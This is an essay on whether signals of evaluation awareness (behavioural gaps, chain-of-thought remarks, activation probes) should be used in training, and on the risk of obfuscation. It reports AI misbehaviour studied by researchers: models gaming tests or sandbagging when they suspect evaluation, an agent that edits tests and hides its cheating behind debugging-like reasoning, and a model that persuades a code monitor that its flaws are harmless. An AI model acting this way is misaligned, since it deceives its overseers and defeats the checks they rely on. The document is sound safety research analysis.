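# Should Signals That Reveal Evaluation Awareness Be Used in Training?

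## Evaluation awareness and the signals that reveal it

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is probably testing it. Before releasing a model, developers give it exam questions, requests for help with crimes, and staged jobs in which it could deceive or sabotage, and they count how often it misbehaves. These counts help them decide whether to release it, but they are informative only if the model behaves in tests roughly as it will with real users. A model that can tell a test from real use could behave differently in each.

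Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models transcripts of conversations from tests and from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and among each company's closed models, the newest scored highest.

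### Recognising a test and acting on it

Those scores measure recognition only. Suppose a coding agent, a model that edits files and runs programs on its own, must make a program pass its checks. It could cheat by writing the expected outputs into the code. It notices that the project has no history and a single, suspiciously convenient flaw, and it concludes that this is a test. If it works honestly and would have done so anyway, its awareness has changed nothing. But if it would cheat for a paying customer and works honestly here only because it recognized the test, it is engaging in evaluation gaming, which means behaving differently because of that recognition, so that the test misrepresents how the model behaves in deployment.

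Gaming can also lower a model's results. Li and colleagues point out that a model may behave worse on a test because it believes actions in a simulation have no consequences, or may deliberately underperform when the test measures a dangerous skill.

Awareness can also be harmless when it occurs equally in testing and deployment. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, ran on models working as research assistants inside an imagined AI company. A model might grow suspicious because the task is odd, or because the environment looks fake, with tools that return implausible output. If real deployment contains the same tasks in the same proportions, suspicion about the task will arise there too, and the test still represents deployment fairly well. Suspicion about a fake environment would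 not arise in deployment, so it makes the test less representative. Developers therefore need to look for a difference between the two settings, and three detection signals (measurements they use to find misbehaviour) are relevant to this.

### The behavioural gap

The most direct signal is the behavioural gap, the difference in how often the model shows some behaviour on test-like and deployment-like inputs. The developer runs the model on both kinds of input, has a grader (usually another language model with written instructions) mark whether each response shows the behaviour, and subtracts one rate from the other.

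The deployment-like half is hard to create. The simplest method is to tell the model that it is serving real users in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of a conversation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that this does not reliably convince models. Text in the writing style of AI researchers raised the rate at which they reported a test by 13% to 27%, regardless of the system prompt. If a model treats both halves as tests, the gap between them shrinks towards zero and the developer is wrongly reassured.

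Test conversations taken from real traffic are far harder for models to recognise as tests than the usual evaluations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took de-identified ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply. Their forecasts of misbehaviour were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they counted in live traffic after release. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 21 times too low, for the model's habit of using the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The method can also miss rare failures, since something that happens once in ten million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of one million.

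Even a well-measured gap can have causes other than evaluation awareness. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), models were properly cautious about causal claims in 91.7% to 100% of cases when the question was framed academically, but much less often when a user wanted practical advice. The models may have learned that people seeking advice like confident answers, which wouldn't require them to suspect a test. A developer needs some evidence that recognizing the test caused a gap before calling it gaming.

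### Statements in the reasoning

Many models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Sometimes it contains a remark such as "this is probably a test". This is known as verbalized evaluation awareness. Developers usually measure it by having a second language model, the judge, read the text and flag such remarks. Souly and colleagues also had people review the flagged transcripts.

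The resulting percentage depends a good deal on what the judge is told to count. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) told their judge to pick the lower category when in doubt, and at least 93.9% of the outputs of each of six open-weight models scored zero. *Value Leakage* (2026) instead tells its judge to flag doubtful cases. Rates from judges with such different instructions are not comparable. A rate also needs a baseline, because ordinary users test models too. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the model's deployment traffic as its baseline. Stated awareness was about as common in the safety tests as in normal use, except in an evaluation built on jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules).

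The report on Beam adds that a model's silence about being tested is no evidence that it is unaware, which is the main weakness of the signal. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites UK AISI's tests of two successive Claude models. When asked after the interaction, the newer model identified tests 45.5% of the time, against 12.5% for its predecessor, but the rate of spontaneous mentions of testing fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Judged by spontaneous mentions alone, awareness would have appeared to be falling. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports almost no stated awareness in most of the open-weight models it surveys, but it is unclear whether those models didn't notice the tests or noticed without saying so.

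Asking the model directly whether a task is a test does not solve this. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) object that the question mentions testing and may give the model the idea. A correct answer afterwards also shows only that the model can recognise the test, not that it did so while working.

Researchers can avoid the difficulty by using a model organism, a model deliberately trained to show a problem so that they can study it and test remedies. A team at UK AISI used one that believes it should write type hints when it is being evaluated. Type hints are optional labels in Python code that state what kind of value a variable holds. An excess of them reveals that this model has recognized an evaluation even when its reasoning never mentions one, but production models have no such built-in signal.

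### Internal activations

A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, which it transforms layer by layer. A probe is a small classifier that detects a property from these numbers, in this case "this is a test".

Heidari and colleagues built theirs from sixteen pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" against "You are talking to an AI evaluator". At a given layer they recorded the activations *a* at the end of each prompt and averaged the differences:

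v = (1/16) × Σ [a(real user) − a(evaluator)]

They scaled *v* to length one. The score of a new prompt *x* is the dot product a(x) · v, which is high for prompts that resemble deployment and low for prompts that resemble tests. In all six models, scores at the best layer separated benchmark questions from real user messages with an AUROC above 0.7. Nguyen and colleagues used a similar method on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and reached 0.816, compared with 0.584 for a classifier based only on prompt length.

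These figures show that the activations differ between the two sets of prompts, but not that the difference represents the idea of a test. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, trained a standard probe to distinguish exam questions from chat messages, then rewrote real user requests in exam format. The probe labelled 94.5% of the rewritten requests as tests and missed every test prompt written in a conversational format. A second probe, trained on tests and real requests in both formats, mislabelled only 7.2% of the rewritten requests, so better training data can fix much of this problem.

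It is harder to tell whether a model recognised a test on one particular prompt. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model organism to print the sign § in its answer when it takes a prompt for an evaluation, then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the reasoning begins. The best of ten probes had a median AUROC of 0.661 across four datasets. One built from contrasting pairs, much like the probe of Heidari and colleagues, scored 0.485, about chance. The sign is only a trained stand-in for recognition, and it followed exam-like formats more than hints about a request's purpose, so recognition may be easier to detect in other models. Still, a probe that separates datasets well may be of little use for judging a single prompt.

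A probe's scores correlate only weakly with the judge's verdicts. Heidari and colleagues compared the two prompt by prompt and found correlations below 0.19 in every model at every layer, mostly no higher than those for a random direction. The signals are still related, since steering the model by adding a vector such as *v* to its activations while it runs can change how often it mentions a test.

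### A worked example

For example, a hypothetical model might misbehave on 100 of 1,000 test-like prompts (10%) and 400 of 1,000 deployment-like prompts (40%). The behavioural gap would be 30 percentage points, and a developer who had only the test results would underestimate the rate of misbehaviour in deployment by a factor of four.

In 200 of the test-like cases, the chain of thought contains "this is a test", and the model misbehaves in 4 of them, or 2%. It misbehaves in 96 of the other 800, or 12%. Excluding the cases that contain the phrase therefore raises the estimate from 10% to 12%, still far below 40%. Either the model recognises many tests without saying so in its chain of thought, or the test prompts differ from the real ones in some other way that affects its behaviour.

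Now suppose a probe separates the two kinds of prompt and scores most of the 800 silent cases as tests. The model may have silently recognized the tests, but the result fits equally well with a probe that reacts to exam formatting. The developer would be wise to try Devbunova's rewriting check before concluding that the model recognized them.

### How a signal enters training

Training changes a model's weights, the stored numbers that determine what it writes. The developer in the example could use any of the three signals in training, in several ways.

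In reinforcement learning the model writes many answers, a scoring rule gives each a reward, and training makes the well-rewarded kind more likely. The developer could deduct points whenever a judge finds "this is a test" in the reasoning. Or the reward could depend on the gap. Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, did this for models that defer to a user's hinted answer. Their reward for one answer is

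−(p − p_ref) × (T − p)

where p is the rate of the behaviour on a given prompt, p_ref is the rate it ought to match, and T is 1 if this answer shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not. With the example's figures, p = 0.40 and p_ref = 0.10, a misbehaving answer earns −0.18 and a clean one +0.12. Once the rates match, both earn nothing.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse, without a separate reward. Donnelly and colleagues used such pairs to train their model organism not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. The worse response was the model's own reasoning, including its talk of evaluation, and the better one was the same reasoning after another model had removed that talk.

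A developer can also supply text for the model to imitate, which it learns to predict piece by piece. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) do this in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*. Their method (BCT) trains the model to reproduce, on a prompt with a cue, the answer it gave without the cue. Their cue was a user's suggestion of the answer. For evaluation awareness, the cue would be whatever marks a prompt as a test. Imran and colleagues stress that, as a side effect, BCT penalises mentioning the cue as well as obeying it, because the answer to copy comes from a prompt without the cue and so does not mention it.

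The remaining way is through the loss, the number that training minimizes. The developer can add the probe's reading as an extra term, which pushes the activations away from the "test" direction. Activation consistency training, a method related to BCT, puts in the loss the squared distance between the model's activations on the cued prompt and the original model's activations on the clean prompt.

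### The principle and the difficulty

Each of these methods can optimise against a signal, which means changing the weights so that the signal shows less misbehaviour. The principle at issue is that developers should not train on the signals they use to detect misbehaviour. The worry is that hiding a behaviour can improve the signal just as well as stopping it. When the signal improves but the behaviour remains, the result is called obfuscation.

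For the invented model, suppose the developer trains on the gap until it closes. Two quite different models could come out.

| | Test-like prompts | Deployment-like prompts | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| After, if the model now behaves alike everywhere | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After, if it has learned to spot the developer's deployment-like prompts too | 10% | 10% | 40% |

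Before release, the developer sees only the first two columns of figures, which are identical for the two outcomes. A held-out signal, kept out of training so that it can serve as independent evidence, might distinguish them. The probe could be that signal, provided that training on the gap has not changed what the probe measures.

Refusing to train also has a drawback, because the developer knows that this model misbehaves on 40% of deployment-like prompts, and keeping the measurement reliable does nothing for the people affected. A developer who knows about a gap has a reason to train against it, but that training may make the measurement that found the gap unreliable. Whether it does, and for which signals and methods, is partly a theoretical question and partly an empirical one.

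## The theoretical case for and against training on a detection signal

The warning against training on detection signals goes back at least to 2022, when Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He expects that training a model against a detector of "unaligned thoughts", meaning thoughts at odds with what its developer wants, would push partly towards better thoughts and partly towards bad thoughts that are harder to detect. In his words, "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability", meaning the developer's ability to read what happens inside the model.

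Training on a detection signal could improve a model's thoughts or just make them harder to detect. Which happens depends on which change is easier to reach from the model's starting point, and we can't determine that by theoretical argument alone.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, turned the warning into a rule in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (March 2025), after OpenAI reported that penalising a model for thoughts of cheating eventually taught it to cheat without writing those thoughts down. Suppose a model produces an output X by some method M, and the developer analyses M with a technique T. Under his rule, the developer may train on X, but never on M or T. For a coding agent, X is the finished code, M includes the chain of thought and the activations, and T is the judge or probe that reads them. He argues that developers rely on T to find misbehaviour, and that a model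 trained on T learns to defeat it, so they lose the ability to see what the model is doing when they most need it.

Keeping the judge's score out of the reward does not fully satisfy the rule. Mowshowitz quotes a fable by Davidad in which Frog shields the chain of thought from the training signal and Toad points out that selection pressure remains. A developer might read the reasoning, discover that the model is exploiting a faulty exercise, and repair it. The developer repairs only the faults it finds this way, so after many rounds, most of the exploits that still earn reward may be ones that the reasoning conceals. OpenAI raised this possibility but had found no evidence of it. Mowshowitz counts any use of the signal that affects any model as some pressure. Taken literally, the rule would then allow a developer to look at a detector but not to act on what it finds, so it makes more sense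 as a warning about how much pressure a signal can take.

Obeying the rule doesn't guarantee that the signal survives, either. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, points out that a sufficiently smart deceptive model can leave its deception out of its reasoning even if no one has trained on that reasoning.

### Where the behavioural gap falls

Under the rule, whether a developer may train on a signal depends on where the signal comes from. Probe scores and chain-of-thought readings come from M, so a developer may not train on them. The behavioural gap comes from X, since the developer computes it from the model's answers, so the wording of the rule allows training on it. But the reason for the rule counts against training on the gap, because the gap is one way developers find out that a model games its tests.

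This conflict does not arise for most misbehaviour. If a model writes rude replies, the developer wants to change those replies, and a polite one is a success in itself. With evaluation gaming, the developer cares about replies to real users but trains on replies to imitation user prompts, so a good reply in training is only evidence of how the model will reply to real users. In another item on his list, Yudkowsky argues more generally that an AI that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, even about whether it has that understanding, so they cannot rely on its behaviour to find out.

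*Thoughts On Evaluation Awareness in Claude Opus 4.5*, a commentary on an Anthropic model, advises against training on synthetic honeypots (staged scenes that give a model an opportunity to do something seriously wrong) if the developer also evaluates with them. The deciding factor, on this view, is how closely the training material resembles the test material. The commentary tentatively favours training on openly hypothetical scenes, then using consistency training so that the model behaves the same way in realistic ones. If a model behaved well whatever it believed about its situation, there would be no gap to measure between its behaviour when it suspects a test and when it does not.

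Two replies to the commentary give reasons this might not work. First, a model trained to answer as though a hint that it is in a test were absent has still read the hint, so it may learn to keep what it knows about its situation out of its reasoning. Rewarding only the final action, as that reply suggests, would leave the model free to mention the hint. Second, the model may come to treat every training prompt as a test. It would then behave consistently throughout training, and the training would have no difference to correct. The rate-matching reward of Imran and colleagues, for example, would be zero for every answer, however the model treated real users.

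### A calculation of when training helps

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* tries to turn the disagreement into a condition that a developer could check. A model schemes if it pursues aims of its own while deceiving its developers about them. The essay divides the models that a training process might produce into three kinds:

- aligned models (A), which behave as intended and do not deceive;
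- weak schemers (W), which the monitor catches at least some of the time;
- strong schemers (S), which evade it.

For evaluation gaming, W would be a model whose gap shows up on the developer's deployment-like prompts. S would be a model that recognises even those prompts as tests.

Suppose training penalises whatever the monitor catches, and that it removes every weak schemer and has no other effect. The remaining possibilities keep their proportions, so the new probability of a strong schemer is

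P(S after training) = P(S) / (P(A) + P(S))

In the essay's example, the developer has several checkpoints (saved versions of a model), perhaps rejected release candidates, all trained in roughly the same way. It runs each one on a batch of situations from deployment, and the monitor classifies 60% of the checkpoints as weak schemers. The developer assumes that strong scheming is at most 10% likely at this level of ability. At that limit, the remaining 30% are aligned models. Filtering out the weak schemers raises the chance of an aligned model from 30% to 75%, but it also raises the chance of a strong schemer from 10% to 25%, since 0.1 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.25.

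Training could do better than a filter if what the model learns generalises. To account for this, the essay defines a generalisation coefficient, R, as the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers, P(A)/P(S), after training divided by the same ratio before training. If R is 1, training only filters. R is above 1 if training favours aligned models, perhaps because the monitor reads activations that are hard to manipulate. R is below 1 if training favours scheming, for example because the monitor is easy to fool and the model is rewarded for fooling it.

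Once the weak schemers are gone, the formula becomes

P(S after training) = P(S) / (P(S) + R × P(A))

This is no larger than P(S) only if P(S) + R × P(A) is at least 1. Before training the three probabilities also add up to 1, so the condition simplifies to

R ≥ 1 + P(W)/P(A)

With the example's figures, R must be at least 1 + 0.6/0.3 = 3.

| R | Aligned after training | Strong schemer after training |
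|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 (pure filtering) | 75% | 25% |
| 2 | 86% | 14% |
| 3 (break-even) | 90% | 10% |
| 6 | 95% | 5% |

With R at 2, training favours aligned models two to one but still makes a strong schemer more likely than before. Unless R is large enough, some of the 60% probability that used to belong to weak schemers shifts to strong ones.

A developer who detects more scheming should therefore be more reluctant to train against it. If the monitor had flagged only 10% of the checkpoints, with strong schemers still at 10%, R would need to be only 1.125. The relevant count is the number of models flagged, since many incriminating transcripts from a single checkpoint may help to specify what the developer wants. The 40% in the earlier worked example is the rate at which one model misbehaved on deployment-like prompts, so it doesn't show how many similarly trained models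 would have a gap.

A reply to the essay points out that restarting is also a filter. The developer never trains on the monitor, but discards any model the monitor flags and trains another from scratch until one passes. If the attempts are independent, the accepted model is a strong schemer with probability 0.25, the same as under pure filtering. This is the selection pressure Toad had in mind.

### How far to trust the calculation

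The condition on R assumes that only strong schemers are dangerous. That is reasonable if the monitor will catch weak schemers before they do much harm, but the essay allows exceptions. If developers are about to hand important decisions over to an AI, a weak schemer could also be catastrophic, and removing as many weak schemers as possible may be worth a higher chance of a strong one. Even when R is high enough, there are reasons not to train on the signal, such as using detectable schemers to demonstrate the problem to others or to estimate how common undetectable ones are.

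The example can be extended by assuming that a weak schemer does a fraction h of the harm that a strong one would do. Expected harm is then 0.10 + 0.60h without training and 0.25 after pure filtering, so filtering reduces harm whenever h is above 0.25. The value of h is small if a monitor stops rare attempts at sabotage, and larger if a behavioural gap affects ordinary users every day. Even then, anyone who expects strong schemers to do enormous damage will put h close to zero.

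Most test-conditional misbehaviour may not be scheming. A reply to the essay defends training away frequent failures that each do little harm, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Developers learn little from seeing the same failure again, and they could use the corrected model for safety research with more confidence.

The assumption of a perfect filter is doubtful. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which researchers removed every transcript that showed evaluation awareness and trained on the rest, but awareness still rose during training. Excluding examples of a trait from the training data therefore does not necessarily keep the trait out of the model. A filter that relies on stated awareness will also miss awareness that the model does not state.

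A model may also change from one of the three kinds to another. One reader of the essay suspects that a model must be a weak schemer before it can become a strong one. If so, training against the monitor could turn weak schemers into strong ones, and R would then be well below 1.

The 10% figure for strong schemers in the example is also a guess, because by definition the monitor never catches one. If the flagged share stays at 60%, changing the guess to 1% lowers the required R to about 2.5. Changing it to 30% leaves only 10% for aligned models and raises the required R to 7.

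R is the hardest quantity to estimate. The essay suggests building several monitors that seem uncorrelated, training against some and testing with the rest, but notes that the result might not carry over to situations nobody measured. A reader who replied doubts that developers can currently find enough suitable monitors. Each would have to detect misbehaviour well and miss different cases from the others. A low correlation between two monitors' scores, such as Heidari and colleagues found between their probe and their judge, isn't enough to show this, because random scores would also be uncorrelated with those of any other monitor.

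The same reader also worries that a company has an incentive to announce that its training worked, and that once the reasoning looks clean, it is much harder for anyone to show otherwise. The essay claims only to have replaced a "vibe-check" about whether to train with one about how well the training will generalise. That is modest, but a developer can use it to decide which evidence about generalisation to ask for.

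### The case for using signals in training

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, rejects the idea that developers may train on X but must never, on principle, train on T. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, he argues that all training optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. A grader's opinion of an answer and a probe score are both proxies. Developers accept training on behaviour and avoid training on the chain of thought, but he sees no fundamental reason to allow one proxy and forbid another before anyone has established how each fails.

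Some things may also be easier to specify from a model's internals. One of Nanda's examples is whether a model acted in a certain way only because it knew it was being trained or watched. This is the central question in evaluation gaming, and a good answer to a test prompt can't settle it, because the answer may look the same whatever the model's reason. A reward based on activations could in principle distinguish the reasons, but it would need a probe that works on individual prompts. The probes that Donnelly and colleagues tried were weak at this, so a reward based on them would often be wrong.

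Nanda also gives a reason to think that training might not break the detector. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a model's weights, generally finds the easiest way to do well on a task. The detector has to be very robust if defeating it is the only way to do well, but if the model can also do well by behaving as intended, defeating the detector only has to be harder than that. He therefore expects these methods to work best when they steer a model toward one of two ways of succeeding, and expects more trouble when they block the only way.

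The risk also depends on whether the developer retrains the probe during training. Nanda worries most about retraining it regularly, say every 100 steps, and continuing to train against it. Each new probe finds whatever trace of the behaviour is left, and the model then learns to remove that trace. He thinks this will eventually make the behaviour impossible to probe for. If the probe is frozen, the model may learn to evade only that probe, and a new one trained afterwards may still work.

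Nanda is less worried about a probe score that enters only through the reward, because the model then gets no direct information about how to change its activations. A reader disagreed, expecting reinforcement learning to teach the model to evade a wider range of probes, while direct gradients would mostly teach it to evade the one in use. Nanda replied that researchers should test this.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues that training on several proxies together might be safe if they are hard to fool at the same time. It cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers trained a model to hide flaws in code. When the only monitor read the finished code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the only monitor read both the reasoning and the code, the model used its reasoning to persuade the monitor that the flaws were harmless. When the model was trained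 against both monitors, it could not use its reasoning to hide flaws better without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. This result from a 2025 model is weak evidence about later models, but it shows that evading several monitors together can be much harder than evading each one separately.

The essay also recommends a more careful response to a detection than a penalty. A judge could describe the misbehaviour in general terms, and the developer could derive a principle from that description and train the model to reason from it. This may address versions of the misbehaviour that the judge would have missed. A penalty is tied to the examples the judge caught, and leaves an incentive for misbehaviour the judge won't catch. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* is similarly open to iterating or even training against detectors, and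 says this is more useful the more robust the detector is.

Nanda's point about proxies can equally support more caution. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes the position of John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who objects even to training on outputs that human raters approve of, because this also rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to notice. He hopes instead that researchers will understand models well enough to write the intended goal directly into the models' internals. Nobody can do this yet, so his position is little help to a developer who has to decide now what to do about a behavioural gap.

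Bronson Schoen, a researcher who replied to Nanda, sees a reason to treat outputs and internals differently. A model's internal processing produces its reasoning, which shapes its behaviour. A developer who trains on behaviour can still check the reasoning, and one who trains on the reasoning can still check the internals, but one who trains on the internals has nothing earlier to check. Nanda replied that "internals" covers many measurements, and that a more complex probe might still work after a simple one has failed.

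Schoen is also concerned that AI companies assume a useful training method does not cause obfuscation until someone shows that it does. He thinks they should assume it does until someone shows otherwise.

### Rejecting a model and training it to pass

Matt MacDermott accepts that training against a detector is a bad idea, but argues that the detector can still help improve models. In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, he imagines a developer with a list of training ideas, of which 10% produce aligned models. The developer has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. A misaligned model that fails needs only a small change to its weights to pass.

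If the developer adds a penalty for failing the test, MacDermott expects the final model to pass but gives it only a 10% chance of being aligned. He thinks training would make the small change that gets a misaligned model past the test, without changing the share of aligned models. He presents this as a judgement about how training behaves, not as a proven result.

Alternatively, the developer could leave the test out of training, run it at the end, and start again with another idea whenever a model fails. Of all the models trained, 9% are aligned and pass (0.10 × 0.90), and another 9% are misaligned and pass (0.90 × 0.10). A model that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being aligned.

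He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice asks passers-by to translate a sentence, and the first person who can probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first person to read it looks up the translation. Both use the same test, but Bob has given people a reason to pass it without speaking French.

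This seems to conflict with the earlier calculation, in which restarting made a strong schemer more likely. In fact the two arguments compare restarting with different alternatives:

| What the developer does | Aligned | Misaligned, test catches it | Misaligned, test misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first model, whatever the test result | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Restarts until a model passes | 50% | 0% | 50% |
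| Trains the model to pass | 10% | 0% | 90% |

MacDermott compares the last two rows, and restarting is clearly better. *When should we train against a scheming monitor?* uses the first row as its baseline, where the developer usually knows when a model is misaligned and can guard against it. In that essay's terms, MacDermott assumes that training on the test has an R of 0.1, although breaking even would require an R of 9.1. Both arguments count against training on detectors if it usually goes as badly as he expects, but neither rules it out if it generalises well.

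Restarting also has limits. MacDermott concedes that if only 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned. Restarting can also be expensive, because 18% of models pass under his original figures, so the developer would need between five and six full training runs on average. Developers also usually use earlier test results to choose what to try next, which optimizes somewhat for passing the test, though he notes that in ordinary machine learning this causes much less trouble than training on the test directly.

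*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects that he holds the share of aligned models fixed. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a model which passes is aligned are

odds after passing = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × odds before the test

In MacDermott's example this is 9 × 1/9 = 1, or even odds. Training on the test could make every model pass, which would reduce the ratio in brackets to 1, and the test would no longer help distinguish aligned models from misaligned ones. If the same training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would still do better than by restarting.

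According to the reply, this is most plausible early in training, when a model is too weak to fake the test and its values are still forming. The reply compares such tests to cultural ones that work on children but often fail on adults. No figures support a rise as large as 60%, so the example shows only that MacDermott's conclusion depends on an assumption about the base rate.

According to the reply, repeated attempts may also not be independent, because the same people, with the same understanding and the same internet data, come up with all the training ideas. If one idea fails, the others are probably worse than they seemed. It would be better to use the failures to identify and drop bad ideas than to keep trying ideas from the same list. For evaluation gaming, that would mean measuring the gap after several training recipes and abandoning those that produce one, without rewarding a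 model for closing it. The measurement would still miss a model that already recognises the deployment-like prompts.

### Dividing the signals

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agrees with Nanda that there is no strong principled reason to train on behaviour and leave the chain of thought alone. In a comment on *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, he says the important thing is to have some test of what a model is really thinking, and never to train on that test or anything remotely similar. He considers the chain of thought the best candidate and would prefer to have several such tests.

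The essay had already proposed using some of the available proxies for training and keeping others for evaluation. It stresses that proxies can be held out to different degrees. A new probe is formally held out from training against an old one, but if both rely on the same feature of the activations, whatever makes one fail will probably make the other fail too. The developer needs evaluation signals that fail in different ways from the training signals.

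The three signals of evaluation awareness are similar enough that training on one can unintentionally change another. For example, bias-augmented consistency training targets the gap but also discourages the model from mentioning the cue, so the developer can't then treat a chain of thought that doesn't mention the cue as independent evidence. Rewarding only the final answer avoids this direct effect, but the reasoning may still change along with the answers, so the developer would have to check whether it remains informative.

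The essay's author and critics disagree about what to do if keeping a signal out of training makes the training worse. In reply to Kokotajlo, the author suggests that good reasoning in high-stakes situations may be hard to achieve if training never comes close to them. Another critic objects that the developer needs a held-out measurement to tell whether training has produced good behaviour or hidden bad behaviour, and should give it up only in a desperate emergency. The author replies that it could be worth accepting evaluation signals that resemble the training signals somewhat more, if that makes much better training possible. The author notes that parents don't usually avoid teaching children how to behave in certain situations just so that they can test them there later. The critic's argument is stronger, because the developer would need some other measurement to be confident enough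 to give up this one.

The developer could train the invented model on the gap using one set of deployment-like prompts and keep a second set, built by a different method, for evaluation. It would also leave the judge and the probe out of training. If the gap closed on the training set but not on the second set, the training had not generalised. If it closed on both, the improvement might extend to real users, or both sets might contain the same clue that they were artificial. The second explanation becomes less likely the more the two sets differ in how they were made.

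## Experiments that train away statements of evaluation awareness

A developer who uses the judge's verdicts in training hopes that once a model stops writing "this is probably a test", it will also stop acting on the thought. OpenAI tried something similar with cheating in early 2025, in the experiment that prompted Mowshowitz's rule. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a coding agent to make failing tests pass. The agent could edit the tests, and it soon learned to do so. They trained a second agent the same way but rewarded it only if a judge found no sign of cheating in its reasoning.

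The second agent cheated less than the first and solved more problems honestly, but it still cheated at a substantial rate. Early in training, the penalty had only benefits. Later, the agent concealed its cheating with reasoning that looked like ordinary debugging, so the judge caught almost none of it. The researchers noticed because they could also detect cheating by undoing the agent's changes to the tests and running the tests again. With only the judge's verdicts, they would have concluded that the second agent had almost stopped cheating.

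Experiments on evaluation awareness need a similar check, which is why most of those below use model organisms.

### When a penalty on reasoning leads to concealment

The effect of a penalty on reasoning may depend on how the penalty relates to the reward for the task. The two can be aligned, orthogonal or in conflict, terms from the title of a paper by Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* discusses. If a developer rewards correct sums and also rewards checking them in writing, the two rewards are aligned, because checking helps with the sums. A reward for British spelling in the reasoning would be orthogonal, since spelling makes no difference to the sums. The rewards conflict when the developer penalises the thoughts that help a model do well on the task, as happened with Baker and colleagues' second agent. Cheating earned the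 task reward and openly planning to cheat lost it, so the agent did best by cheating without an open plan.

Evaluation awareness could fall under any of the three categories, depending on what the model does with it. A model might behave well in training because it recognises the prompts as tests, and it might have to work this out in writing. The task reward then encourages it to recognise tests while the penalty discourages it from saying so, and the two conflict. If the model recognises tests but behaves the same anyway, the penalty is orthogonal to the task and removes a harmless remark without changing the behaviour. The rewards would be aligned if the task reward favoured behaving the same in tests and real use, because the model would then gain nothing by working out which one it was in.

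There is some evidence for conflict in ordinary training. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) studies metagaming, its term for reasoning about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario the model was given. The paper examines part of the reinforcement learning that produced o3, a 2025 reasoning model, before any safety training. Remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% on alignment evaluations, although this stage included no such environments.

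In one of the evaluations, o3 learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to underperform. It mentioned being evaluated more often as training went on in this version, but not in one where scoring below the threshold would block deployment. The model therefore seems to write about evaluation more when the thought affects which answer it should give. This doesn't prove that such thoughts earned it more reward, but OpenAI considers them useful enough that heavy reinforcement learning might generally favour them. If so, penalising mentions of evaluation would give the model a reason to keep thinking about it without writing about it.

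### Whether the statements affect behaviour

Training away a model's remarks about being tested can reduce gaming only if those remarks affect what the model does. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, checked whether they do by editing the model's reasoning. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo describes the results in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers removed remarks about being evaluated, and decreased when they inserted such remarks from the model's other transcripts into reasoning that had none.

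Editing clearly changed the behaviour but did not fully determine it. Hobbhahn suggests that the model may be weighing several considerations at once, or that it may still partly recognise the test after the visible remark is deleted. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports a similar result in a model organism. Steering the model towards recognising a test increased its test-like behaviour without a proportional increase in statements of awareness. When it did state its awareness, the statement reinforced the change in behaviour.

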